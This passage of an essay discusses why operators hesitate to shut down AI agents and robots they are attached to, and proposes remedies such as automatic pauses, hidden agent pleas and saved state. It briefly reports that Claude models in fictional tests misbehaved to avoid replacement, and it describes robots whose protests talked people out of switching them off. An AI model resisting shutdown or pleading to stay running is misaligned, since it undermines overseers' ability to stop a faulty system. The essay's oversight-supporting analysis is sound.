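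Bomb-disposal teams are a good comparison for people who work with a machine every day. For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they use to inspect and disarm explosives. Some described the robots in human terms, though they did not expect the same things from a robot as from a human teammate.

Soldiers told Carpenter that their attachment to robots did not affect their performance, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Schroeder reports in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* that when an explosion destroyed a robot, soldiers' first reaction was often anger at losing expensive equipment, and some also felt a sense of loss.

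Carpenter was less confident than the soldiers that attachment did not affect their decisions. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," Carpenter told University of Washington Magazine in *Soldiers robots share a bond researcher says*. The interviews cannot settle this, because they recorded what soldiers believed about their own decisions, and such beliefs may not match behaviour. Pilots who continued unstable approaches, for example, rated themselves as willing to challenge a colleague. Carpenter's warning is also a prediction that the interviews did not test, since they did not measure whether attached soldiers hesitated longer before sending a robot towards a bomb.

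*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) repeats two stories from a 2009 news article. One soldier brought a damaged robot called Scooby-Doo to a repair shop in tears. Another ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The second soldier may have been fond of the robot, or may have known the team would need it the next day.

Wood's main argument is that people who supervise an unpredictable AI system need long experience with it to sense when it is about to fail, and that this experience also creates attachment. Wood suggests teaching handlers that machines are replaceable, and keeping the AI program separate from the vehicle or robot it controls so that losing the machine does not mean losing the program. Wood has not tested either proposal. If Wood is right, the operator who says good morning to Pip may notice a fault before anyone else does but also be the most reluctant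 to shut Pip down.

### The moral objection

An operator may also object to a shutdown on principle, and AI companies disagree about whether such an objection could be sound. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Business Standard reported this in October 2026, when the company banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models.

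Anthropic has also changed how it retires models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that define a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they have about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

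Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He believes that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. If he is right, concern for an agent's welfare could make a future agent harder to stop.

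Anthropic gives a safety argument for the opposite approach. In some of its fictional test scenarios, Claude models misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and the company hoped that retiring models more carefully would make this less likely. Experiments could therefore examine part of this disagreement, such as whether attention to welfare makes models resist shutdown more or less, but it is harder to test whether any model can suffer.

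An operator's growing conviction that Pip has feelings is weak evidence of whether it does. Kirk and colleagues varied only the chatbot's manner in their four-week trial, and people who talked to the warmer chatbots moved about 5 points further towards believing that AI is really conscious than people who talked to the colder ones. A friendly tone can produce this belief whether or not it is true.

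Neither Anthropic's position nor Suleyman's gives the company a reason to leave a faulty agent running. Anthropic still retires models, and shutting down Pip would not affect the weights of the model behind it, which the vendor would keep running for other customers. The company could, however, delete Pip's memory, settings and past conversations, which distinguish Pip from any other agent built on that model. Storing a copy of these costs very little and helps the engineer find the fault. The company may have to remove customers' personal details from the copy, but keeping the rest would answer much of the objection to shutting Pip down without delaying the shutdown.

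### What a reversible pause changes

In Bartneck's experiment, participants believed they were about to erase a personality permanently. Pausing Pip for an hour erases nothing, which should remove most of an operator's worry about losing Pip. If the operator's worry is moral, the possible harm to Pip is limited to an hour in which the program makes no requests to the model, while a faulty agent is already harming customers.

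But people do not respond only to whether a stop is reversible, and a plea can make a temporary stop seem final. Anyone could have switched the Nao robot back on, yet 13 people left it running after it protested.

How the shutdown looks may also matter. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robot arm that seemed to take an interest, then switched it off when an experimenter asked. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the rest it folded slowly inward before the motors cut out. Of the 20 who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the shutdown in negative terms such as "dying", while 17 of the 20 who saw it fold used neutral terms such as "going to sleep".

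All the students pressed the button before seeing how the arm would shut down, so the experiment does not show that a gentler shutdown makes people more willing to stop a machine. Someone who has seen the arm collapse might hesitate the next time, but Oberlender and Erel did not test a second shutdown. The slow folding also made students rate the robot as more likeable and more alive, which could strengthen attachment. For Pip, a plain label such as "Pause: conversations and settings are saved" would be safer than an animation of it falling asleep.

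Reversibility can also prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied about 800 posts from Reddit communities for users of AI companions. People who thought they could get a lost companion back tended to try one repair after another. People who considered the loss final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. The pattern is loose, since the paper's summary also lists repeated repairs among people who considered the loss permanent. Still, an engineer who is fond of Pip could spend weeks on "one more fix" while Pip stays paused. The company's deadline for deciding on a shutdown guards against this.

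### Remedies for a small team

No experiment has tested how to help a team stop an AI agent it is attached to. The table separates what researchers have tested in other settings from what a team would have to infer.

| Remedy | Tested | Inferred for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the agent's reply from the person stopping it | People switched off silent robots far more often than protesting ones | Hiding a written plea has a similar effect |
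| Give the agent a plain tone | Colder chatbots produced less attachment than warmer ones | Less attachment leads to fewer refusals |
| Rotate the duty to stop it | Nothing on attachment | Time away from the agent weakens the bond |
| Choose a decider with little daily contact | New decision-makers were less committed to failing investments | They are also less swayed by affection |
| Agree on triggers beforehand | Preset rules reduced commitment to failing investments | They also work against affection |
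| Hear objections after the pause | Nothing on attachment | People pause sooner if they know they can object later |

Hiding Pip's reply has the most direct support, because Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned which participants received a plea, and the plea changed what people did. The company's stop script can shut Pip down without showing the operator the reply. The engineer can read it afterwards in case it contains something useful, such as which customer record was only partly changed.

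Rotating the stop duty between the two operators is a weak safeguard if both go on reading Pip's conversations, because neither has any less contact with it. Moving one of them to other work for a month would reduce contact, but the company has only two operators and would lose some of the familiarity that Wood considers necessary for noticing faults.

Once someone has paused Pip, the finance manager, who rarely sees its messages, is a better choice to decide whether to shut it down. The people who know Pip best would still be the ones to notice problems. However, someone who rarely deals with the agent may also dislike it. In the German experiment, people with very negative attitudes towards robots took about as long to switch off a protesting robot as a silent one. A finance manager who never wanted an AI agent might resist any plea from Pip but also shut it down over a trivial fault, so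 the operators should present the evidence and explain what the team would probably lose without Pip.

Agreed triggers give a reluctant operator a reason to act that doesn't depend on how they feel that day. They may not be enough, because when Őrsi and colleagues told people to switch off the robot, it talked a third of them out of it. Where software can count the errors, it should pause Pip automatically. An operator then has to argue for turning Pip back on, and that request is easier to resist than one to leave it running.

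According to Carpenter, bomb-disposal teams encourage members to give their views during a mission before the team leader decides. The company should instead pause the agent first and hear views afterward, because a pause does little harm, while a faulty agent keeps paying refunds as people talk. The operator who objects should get a fixed time to speak, perhaps the same afternoon, and should say what they are worried about losing.

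If someone is worried about a backlog of messages, the founder can bring in help or restart only the part of Pip that answers them. If the operator would miss Pip, the engineer can show that its memory is safe and say when the team will decide whether to restart it. If someone objects on moral grounds, the team can ask what Pip might lose that a saved copy would not preserve. The objector can also speak when the team considers a restart, but cannot veto keeping Pip off.

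If the team decides to shut down the system, it could offer the attached operator the chance to carry out the shutdown. In the Reddit posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied, people who ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure than those who had an ending imposed on them. But those people had also chosen to leave, and the operator has not, so the operator should be free to decline. Someone else should be ready to shut the system down if the operator hesitates.
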